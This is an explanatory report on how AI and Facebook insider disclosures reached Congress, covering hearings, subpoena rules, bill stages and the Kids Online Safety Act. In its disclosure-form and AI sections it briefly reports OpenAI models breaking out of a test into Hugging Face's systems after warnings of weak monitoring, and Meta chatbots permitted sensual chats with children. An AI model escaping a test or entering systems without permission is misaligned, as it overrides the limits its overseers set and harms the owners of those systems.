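# What happens after AI disclosures reach legislators, and why action often stalls

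## What is an AI disclosure, and what can a legislature do with it?

An AI disclosure is information about an AI company's conduct or products that reaches a legislature through an insider or a leaked document, without the company's consent. Lawmakers depend on such information because the companies hold most of the evidence about their systems' behavior and security. In the United States, disclosures have often led to hearings but seldom to federal laws.

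William Saunders, who had spent three years on the technical staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made an AI disclosure to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 17, 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) states that for long periods Saunders or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. Saunders also called for outside testing before and after a system's release, and for an independent oversight body.

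The request for legal protection became a bill in May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defense authorization. The proposal still needed a vote two months later, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which supports such a law. It is unclear how much Saunders influenced the bill. Other insiders had already asked for similar protection. The hearing was also the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that two-year Congress, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

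### Four forms of disclosure

Public testimony gives legislators a named person to question. A senator can confirm when Saunders worked at OpenAI and in what job, press for details, and compare the answers with those of other witnesses. Testimony alone cannot establish that the access controls were weak, because that would take the company's own logs or security reviews, which a former employee will not normally have. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that former insiders also testified to the New York City Council in October 2026, including Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

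Leaked documents let a legislator compare what a company says privately with what it says publicly, but how much anyone can check depends on who holds the text. In May 2024 the news site Vox published agreements that restricted what OpenAI's departing employees could say, so senators could read the terms themselves before they questioned the company (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). The emails behind a *New York Times* report of September 29, 2026 were harder to use. According to the opening of that report, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of a test and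 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month after the report, twenty House Democrats pointed out that OpenAI's earlier reply to Congress had left out these warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The discrepancy is real, but the lawmakers were relying on a newspaper's reading of the emails. Testimony and documents are strongest together, as when Frances Haugen testified in 2021 about internal Facebook research that she had copied.

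An insider can also go to a member of Congress or a staff member in confidence. *Members Working with Whistleblowers*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, says the House's code of conduct requires offices to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The Ombuds is a nonpartisan office that advises the House on these contacts and cannot accept disclosures itself. Its *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* advises insiders to begin with a short summary and a timeline, hold back the documents at first, and draw up a "roadmap" of records that Congress could request. Staff can then question the source over weeks and learn exactly what to ask the company for. Other legislators and the public cannot judge a source they know nothing about, so they have only the office's word for the claim until someone obtains the records on the roadmap.

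Open letters give legislators the least to check. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024, called on AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six anonymously. A legislator could confirm that the seven named people had worked where they said, and could take the number of signatures as a sign that the worry was not one person's grievance. But the letter contained no incident to investigate or document to request. It did explain that insiders wanted a new law because ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act. Three months later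 Saunders, one of the thirteen, attached the letter to the Senate testimony, putting its general appeal on the record beside a specific claim about security.

### Getting answers: intake, hearings, letters and subpoenas

When an insider makes a disclosure to Congress, the office that receives it decides whether to take it up. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns insiders that congressional offices have "far more work than bandwidth" and no obligation to work with whistleblowers. Its *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* lists follow-up among the steps for handling a case, but this is guidance, not a requirement to respond. The insider's choice of office also matters, because only some members sit on a committee with jurisdiction, meaning the authority to hold hearings on the subject and send bills about it to the chamber.

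If a committee is interested, its chair can call a hearing. Witnesses make short oral statements, submit longer written ones and take questions from members in turn. A hearing puts claims on the record and draws the attention of colleagues and the press, and it doesn't have to concern a bill. People can decline an invitation to attend. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Senator Josh Hawley's invitation to a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in on September 30, 2026.

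Any member can send letters and written questions, which makes them the most common tool but also a weak one. After Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, the company replied within three weeks. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released its logs, and he listed nine sets of questions still open. A letter from a committee's leaders is stronger because the company knows they may be able to take further action if it refuses. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, for example, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

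A legislature can go further by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Garvey (2021), an attorney at Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, quoted the Supreme Court to explain to a House subcommittee that subpoenas are needed because "mere requests" can be "unavailing" and volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

Each committee's rules determine who may issue a subpoena, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) compares them. Most House committees leave the decision to the chair. The chair of Energy and Commerce must notify the ranking member, the leader of the minority party on the committee, and where practicable consult that member 72 hours ahead, but does not need the member's consent. Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's agreement or a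 committee vote. The Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee heard Saunders, follows this rule. On the Commerce Committee, a ranking member who does not object within 72 hours, excluding weekends, can no longer block the chair. The chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can act alone after giving notice, and the committee's subcommittees, including the one that invited Altman, may adopt their own subpoena rules.

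Members of the minority usually cannot issue a subpoena under any of these arrangements, because the majority party supplies every chair and, on almost every committee, most of the votes. A Senate ranking member can often block a subpoena, or at least force a vote on it, but cannot issue one alone. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so Democrats such as Casar could write letters and hope that a Republican chair shared their interest. In the House, even a chair needs the full chamber to authorize enforcement against a witness who defies a subpoena.

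### Changing the law: from bill to implementation

None of these tools changes the law, so a member who wants to change it must introduce a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps that follow. The first is referral, the assignment of the bill to a committee. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one as primary. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee that handles its main subject. An AI bill that touches consumer protection, national security and the courts can therefore come before several House committee chairs at once.

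Each committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and the chair chooses among them. A chosen bill goes to markup, a meeting where members amend it and vote on whether to report it (send it to the full chamber). Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor. Subcommittees can hold hearings and, on some committees, markups, but only a full committee can report a bill. Subcommittees held both the Saunders hearing and the one that Altman declined to attend, so neither panel could send a bill to the Senate floor, however persuaded its members were.

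Many bills that committees report never get a floor vote. In the House, majority leaders decide what comes up. The House passes most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Other bills come up under terms the Rules Committee drafts and need only a simple majority. In the Senate, a bill can move quickly if no senator objects. If one does, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and it can take 60 to begin it. Both chambers must agree to identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

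Bills often don't follow this path. Senators can usually offer amendments on any subject, so they can add a proposal to a must-pass bill, one that Congress treats as unavoidable, instead of waiting years for a separate vote. Grassley and Coons were trying this with the defense authorization bill.

Even after a bill is signed, agencies may have to write rules before the law has its intended effect. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which included a whistleblower program. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a later rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and not the act itself, made it a violation merely to impose an agreement silencing employees.

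### How far a disclosure got, and what counts as a stall

These steps form a scale for comparing disclosures. A disclosure's position on the scale is the furthest step that any response to it has reached.

| Stage reached | What has to happen | Who controls it in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee takes public testimony on the matter | The chair |
| Inquiry | Legislators formally demand answers or documents | Any member by letter; usually the chair if compulsion is needed |
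| Bill introduced | A member files a bill that addresses the matter | Any member |
| Reported by committee | The full committee votes to send the bill to its chamber | The chair and a committee majority |
| Passed by one chamber | The House or the Senate approves the bill | Majority leaders, and in the Senate usually 60 votes |
| Enacted | Both chambers approve one text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Both chambers and the president |
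| In force | The law's obligations take effect | The dates in the law, and sometimes an agency |

The first two stages can come in either order, and a bill can advance without either. The scale measures only formal progress, so a weak law ranks above a strong bill. A law that follows a disclosure did not necessarily result from it. Saunders, for example, endorsed an oversight framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed.

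A stall is a halt of a year or more at one stage, or the death of a bill when the legislature's term ends. A bill in Congress can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Grassley's bill will lapse then unless Congress enacts it first, alone or as part of another measure. To revive it, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and seek a new referral.

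A stall is better evidence of resistance when a bill has had longer to advance. A bill from May 2025 will have had about twenty months, while one from September 2026 will have had less than four, which is hardly enough to show that anyone was resisting it. It is too early to say that hearings held in the autumn of 2026 have stalled.

### Effects outside legislation, and reasons not to act

A disclosure can lead to change even if no bill passes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, without a new law, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Regulators can also use powers they already have. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a record number of cases over silencing agreements in fiscal 2024. Courts are a third route. On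 September 29, 2026, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company and its AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The suit shows that the courts are available, but not that an insider's warning led to their use, because OpenAI had itself made the break-in public.

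Legislators may also look at the evidence and decide against acting. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted the premise, asking why a government that restricts the internet so severely would let uncontrolled AI agents loose. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Liu that existing state and federal laws might already cover the incident, but would have preferred a clearer statute.

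A legislator who shares Ernst's view and votes against a pause has not neglected the warning. But Ernst's argument is only about whether to slow AI development, and Ernst wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued work. It doesn't justify leaving a whistleblower bill without a vote or accepting a company's incomplete answers.

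## What happened after Facebook's internal research reached Congress?

Congress has had five years to act on Facebook's internal research, longer than on any of the AI disclosures that followed. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the company's civic integrity team, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The main bill that resulted, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but is still not law.

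### The documents, and Facebook's reading of them

The *Journal* began publishing its reports on September 13, 2021. Some of the documents described a program that exempted politicians, celebrities and other prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. In others, employees warned that a 2018 change to the news feed rewarded angry posts, or complained about the company's weak response to human traffickers and drug cartels abroad. Senators focused on a smaller group of documents about teenagers on Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app.

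Much of this research dated from 2019. For one study, the company's researchers ran focus groups and diary exercises with 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 more in the United States and Britain. Of those who had felt unattractive, more than 40 percent said the feeling began on Instagram. Among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British users and 6 percent of the Americans traced them to the app. A separate survey asked users in several countries whether Instagram made difficult experiences better or worse. Thirty-two percent of teenage girls said that when they already felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse, a figure that also appears in techyes.pages.dev's *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024), a copy of an article from the news site The Verge. One internal slide stated more bluntly that Instagram made body image issues worse for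 one in three teenage girls.

Facebook disputed that summary and published two of the slide decks with its own notes in late September. It pointed out that the one in three were girls who already had body image problems, not all girls. On eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook also said that only about 1 percent of the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram, and that some findings were based on just 40 people.

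The company was right that the slide overstated the result. But by Facebook's own reading, about a third of the girls who felt bad about their bodies said the app made things worse, and they are the users a safety team would worry about most. A survey of what teenagers believe about an app also cannot establish what the app did to them, whether their answers are reassuring or alarming. Better evidence would have required experiments or detailed usage records, which the company could produce but senators could not.

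### From Haugen's testimony to a 91–3 vote

Haugen testified on October 5, 2021 to a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as ranking member. She said Facebook had repeatedly put profit ahead of its users' safety. She asked for a dedicated regulator with technical staff and for outside access to the company's data. She also wanted Congress to narrow Section 230, which shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts, so that it would no longer protect companies' decisions about ranking algorithms. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that evening that the charge about profit was untrue. That autumn, Haugen gave similar evidence in London and Brussels, where legislators were already working on broader laws.

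Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, after more hearings with Facebook and Instagram executives. Its central provision was a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. In the Senate's text, the duty covers how platforms create and use design features such as endless scrolling and automated recommendations, and the harms include several related to mental health. The bill would also make platforms turn on protective settings for minors by default and respond to users' reports of harm. It would leave enforcement mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the existing consumer-protection agency, rather than create the regulator that Haugen had asked for.

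The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act unanimously in July 2022, but the full Senate never took it up, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed it on July 30, 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but House leaders never held a floor vote, and the bill died again in January 2025.

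### The case against the Act

In December 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson gave a substantive reason for the halt, saying Congress had to be sure that the duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Opponents expect platforms facing large fines over vaguely defined harms to remove too much. Platforms might take down educational material about being gay, or advice on healthy eating that regulators could confuse with material promoting eating disorders.

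This worry crosses party lines. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech", as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the children's privacy bill, fears that officials could use the Act against LGBTQ young people. He said in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the FTC's conduct under President Trump had increased that danger.

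The sponsors responded in February 2024 by tying the duty more closely to design features. They also removed state attorneys general's power to enforce it, because critics feared that officials in conservative states would use it against LGBTQ material. Several national LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition. In December 2024, after talks with the social media company X, the sponsors added a ban on enforcement based on the viewpoints users express.

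Whether these changes are enough depends on whether regulators can judge a design without judging the content it delivers. They probably can for autoplay or late-night notifications. A recommendation system is harder to judge this way because it harms a girl with an eating disorder mostly through the posts it selects. A platform with a duty to prevent that harm has to decide which posts about food are dangerous, even if the law never requires it to remove any.

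The duty also depends on who decides what is reasonable. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that this could change with each administration. The Supreme Court made that more likely in June 2026 by ruling that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A ban on viewpoint-based enforcement would still let companies challenge an abusive FTC in court, but many would find it cheaper to remove the posts at issue.

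Age checks raise a separate problem. Civil liberties groups have long opposed bills that require or even encourage them, as Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026) noted. The bill the Senate passed in 2024 explicitly did not require platforms to verify ages. But if the law holds a platform responsible for minors it should have recognized, the platform has a strong incentive to check everyone's age, perhaps with identity documents or face scans.

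These are serious reasons to amend the Act or vote against it. They don't explain why the House never voted on either version in 2024, when members could have rejected the Senate's text or passed the weaker one and negotiated with the Senate.

### Two versions in 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. Both parties' Senate leaders cosponsored it, including Majority Leader John Thune, who has the most control over floor time. The bill still waited almost fifteen months for a markup, though Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, supported it. CT Mirror reported that at a rally in May 2026, parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths chanted "Mark it up!" and Cruz promised to do so without committing to a date. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5. By then it had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's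 *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that included a House version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care. The vote was 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, as Axios reported in *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Democrats also objected that the package would preempt stronger state laws.

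The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its ranking member, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a compromise, which the House passed on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. Bernard (2026) compared the March and June texts in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The June version left more protective state laws in place and moved closer to the Senate's position on when a platform is responsible for knowing that a user is a minor. The March version applied only if the platform actually knew or willfully disregarded the user's age, while the June version, for most purposes, also covered a platform that should have known.

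The House text did not restore the duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have reasonable policies to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. The list leaves out the mental health harms that made Haugen's documents famous. Teenagers could still opt out of personalized recommendations and limit their time on a platform, which might help some of the girls in Instagram's surveys. But Meta would have no general duty to act on a finding that Instagram's design was making eating disorders or depression worse.

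Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who voted for the package, called it "a good first step" in Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, adding that his party was not in the majority. The Senate sponsors would not accept it. Blumenthal had already called the revised House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and Blackburn called it "toothless" at the August markup. Their position is consistent because the duty is the part of the bill that would cover mental-health harms. It also leaves families without both the duty and the default settings and reporting systems on which the two chambers largely agree.

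A second negotiation made agreement harder. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the White House offered in June to support the Act and other online safety measures in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Blackburn worked on such a deal but insisted on the duty of care. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed tying child safety to what she called "bad AI policy", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed among themselves about how many state laws to preempt. The offer gave the Act a powerful ally but tied it to a dispute unrelated to Instagram.

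As of early December 2026, the Senate bill's last recorded step is its committee approval on August 5. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, told The Record that Thune might avoid a vote because ending debate would take so much floor time. Senators have put a different child-safety measure into a package of amendments to the defense authorization bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. That measure, from Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

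If neither version of the Kids Online Safety Act becomes law by January 3, 2027, both will lapse. The Act has stalled three times, at the end of two Congresses and during the long wait for a Senate markup after May 2025. But each chamber has now passed a version, though in different Congresses, and the two chambers disagree about fewer provisions than they did in 2024.

### What later Meta witnesses added

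Four more former employees of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, testified to Senate Judiciary subcommittees over the next four years. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, testified on November 7, 2023. He brought results from a 2021 survey of about 238,000 users, far larger than the study of 2,500 teenagers. The survey asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days, rather than for their opinions about Instagram's effects. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13 percent reported unwanted sexual advances. Béjar had emailed the findings to Zuckerberg on the day of Haugen's testimony, so senators could ask what the company's leaders had done with them.

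Meta replied that such surveys measure users' perceptions, not how much material breaks its rules. That is true, but an unwanted advance can harm a child whether or not it breaks a rule. In January 2024 the full Judiciary Committee questioned Zuckerberg and four other chief executives, and Zuckerberg apologized to bereaved parents in the room. The Senate passed the Act six months later. Béjar's evidence may have helped, although the sponsors had been gathering votes since well before the hearing.

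Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, raised a wider set of concerns when she testified to Congress on April 9, 2025. She mainly alleged that Facebook had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools while trying to enter the Chinese market, and had misled Congress about it. She also said the company had let advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless, for example after a girl deleted a selfie. Meta called the testimony false and said it does not operate its services in China. A month earlier, at Meta's request, an arbitrator had barred Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir, so the hearing gave her a forum she could not easily have found elsewhere. Senators had already begun asking Meta for records about China. The disclosure led to a hearing and an inquiry, but it produced no federal law.

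Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of Meta's virtual-reality products, testified on September 9, 2025, a few weeks after Reuters published leaked Meta rules for chatbots' conversations with children. They said that after Haugen's disclosure, company lawyers had restricted research into harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the team to delete the recording.

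Meta said that privacy rules require it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022. The number of studies does not show whether lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions. If they did, the 2021 disclosure helped lead Meta to produce less evidence that anyone could disclose later. The House's KIDS Act could also reduce research, because it would ban product research on minors unless a company used it solely to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety. Instagram's 2019 studies might qualify for that exception, but a cautious company could still decide to study teenagers less.

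Congress was still holding hearings more than five years after Haugen's appearance. On November 17, 2026, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from survivors and experts about child exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox.

### Where the research had more effect

State attorneys general could act without a new law. A bipartisan group opened an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, six weeks after Haugen testified. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, while eight others and the District of Columbia filed their own suits. The states accused Meta of designing features to keep children hooked while misleading the public about the risks. Internal research is especially useful for a claim that a company misled the public because it can show what the company knew when it told parents its products were safe, whereas in Congress it only helps persuade members that they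 need a new law.

Lawsuits also produced evidence that Haugen had not copied, because lawyers can make a company hand over records before a trial. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed because participants' expectations could have shaped their answers. Even with that weakness, a study that changes people's behavior gives better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of their opinions.

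Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law. The state's evidence included material from online accounts on which investigators posed as children, internal documents, and testimony from former employees, so the verdict cannot be credited to Haugen alone. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

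The Los Angeles jurors had to decide under ordinary negligence law whether the companies had taken reasonable care in designing their products. The Senate's duty of care would raise a similar question, but Congress was still arguing over whether to write such a duty into a statute. A verdict for one plaintiff does not set default protections for every child, and higher courts may overturn it. But it makes the terms of any federal law more important, because a weak law that made such suits harder could leave families worse off than no law. Critics of the House's KIDS Act worry that it would make suits over design features harder, according to an Axios report that Bernard cites.

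By October 2026, Connecticut, one of the states in the 2023 federal suit, was due to receive money from a settlement with Meta. Hagen (2026) called it a "landmark settlement" in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*. Advocates in Connecticut were still pressing Congress to pass the Act.

The company made some changes sooner. Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13 on September 27, 2021, two weeks after the first *Journal* report and before Haugen testified. In September 2024, seven weeks after the Senate vote, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts. These make teenagers' profiles private by default, limit who can message them and require users under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The threat of the Act may have contributed, but so may the lawsuits and new state laws.

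Voluntary changes are also hard for outsiders to rely on. In September 2025, Béjar and a group of researchers and advocates reported that 64 percent of the 47 Instagram safety features they tested were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools, and until a law requires outside audits, parents have to decide which account to believe. The House's bill would require platforms to pay for such audits of their compliance, which could help settle these disputes.

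| Date | What happened | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| October 5, 2021 | Haugen testifies to a Senate Commerce subcommittee | Hearing |
| February 16, 2022 | Blumenthal and Blackburn introduce the Kids Online Safety Act | Bill introduced |
| July 27, 2022 | Senate Commerce Committee approves it | Reported by committee |
| January 3, 2023 | Congress ends and the bill dies | Stall |
| May 2, 2023 | Sponsors reintroduce the bill | Bill introduced |
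| July 27, 2023 | Senate Commerce Committee approves it again | Reported by committee |
| November 7, 2023 | Béjar testifies | Hearing |
| July 30, 2024 | Senate passes the bill, 91–3 | Passed by one chamber |
| January 3, 2025 | Congress ends without a House floor vote | Stall |
| April 9, 2025 | Wynn-Williams testifies | Hearing |
| May 14, 2025 | Sponsors reintroduce the bill | Bill introduced |
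| September 9, 2025 | Sattizahn and Savage testify | Hearing |
| June 29, 2026 | House passes the KIDS Act without the duty of care, 267–117 | Passed by one chamber |
| August 5, 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee approves the Senate bill after almost fifteen months | Reported by committee |
| Early December 2026 | Neither version is law; both lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress acts | Furthest stage: passed by one chamber |

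## What became of AI insiders' warnings and leaks up to mid-2026?

The main AI disclosures of 2024 and 2025 had not led to a federal law by early December 2026. They concerned OpenAI's contracts with departing employees, safety and security at the leading AI companies, and Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children. Senators responded with letters and hearings, and later bills. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which addresses the insiders' request for legal protection, had sponsors from both parties but went more than a year without a committee vote.

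### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox published agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to promise never to criticize it. Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could take equity back, but Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave the company this power. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

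The Right to Warn letter, which Kokotajlo and twelve others signed that June, asked companies to end such contracts and not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Congress later considered a narrower proposal, which would protect employees who report to the government or to managers.

In July 2024, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Grassley's office gave reporters a copy of their letter. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up government whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid agreements that impede reports to the agency, even at private companies. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Ten months later, when Grassley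 introduced his bill, the SEC had announced no case over the agreements.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on July 22. They asked whether it would enforce the agreements, let the government test its next model before release, and honor an earlier promise of computing power for safety research. Altman replied publicly on August 1 that OpenAI had voided the promises not to criticize it and was arranging early access to the model for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

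Altman's answer about computing power was harder to check. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to one team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team, by then disbanded, had never received that share. Altman now spoke of 20 percent for safety efforts across the whole company. Senators could not tell whether OpenAI had met that target because they did not know what it counted as safety work.

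Grassley sent Altman a separate letter about the agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 statement about his bill, mentions the letter but no reply. The dispute reached the inquiry stage within three months and the next stage, an introduced bill, in May 2025. Grassley and Schatz were both among the sponsors.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

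Three other witnesses testified with Saunders on September 17, 2024, before a subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as ranking member. One of them, Helen Toner, had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. She asked for transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection, research on measuring AI systems, more technical expertise in government, and clear rules on who is liable for harm.

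David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, argued that companies would not regulate themselves. He urged senators to enact the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published a year earlier, which included licensing and liability for developers. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, wanted developers to document their training data and test how well their systems work for different groups of people.

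Several of these requests later appeared in proposed legislation:

| Request | Witnesses | Later proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Saunders, Toner | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 |
| Outside testing before release | Saunders | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
| Liability for harm | Toner, Harris | AI LEAD Act, September 2025 |
| Transparency rules and outside audits | Toner | Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 |

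The Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy testing program and bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they take part. The AI LEAD Act, from Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has consecutive sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers. None of these proposals is law. They match Mitchell's requests less well, because the testing and transparency provisions are for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, while she was also worried about ordinary systems.

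Blumenthal and Hawley had already called for testing and liability measures in 2023, so those bills did not originate with the hearing. The hearing may have had more influence on the whistleblower bill, which Hawley cosponsored. But Grassley said in 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right", according to his office. Those private conversations may have mattered more than the public testimony, though outsiders cannot compare their influence.

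### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. The rules let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages about children an error, and removed them after Reuters asked.

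Senators therefore did not need to establish what Meta's rules had been, but they still did not know how often its chatbots had behaved this way, because the document recorded only what the company permitted. Hawley, who by then chaired the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, opened an inquiry the next day. He asked Meta for every draft of the rules, reports of incidents and the names of the people responsible.

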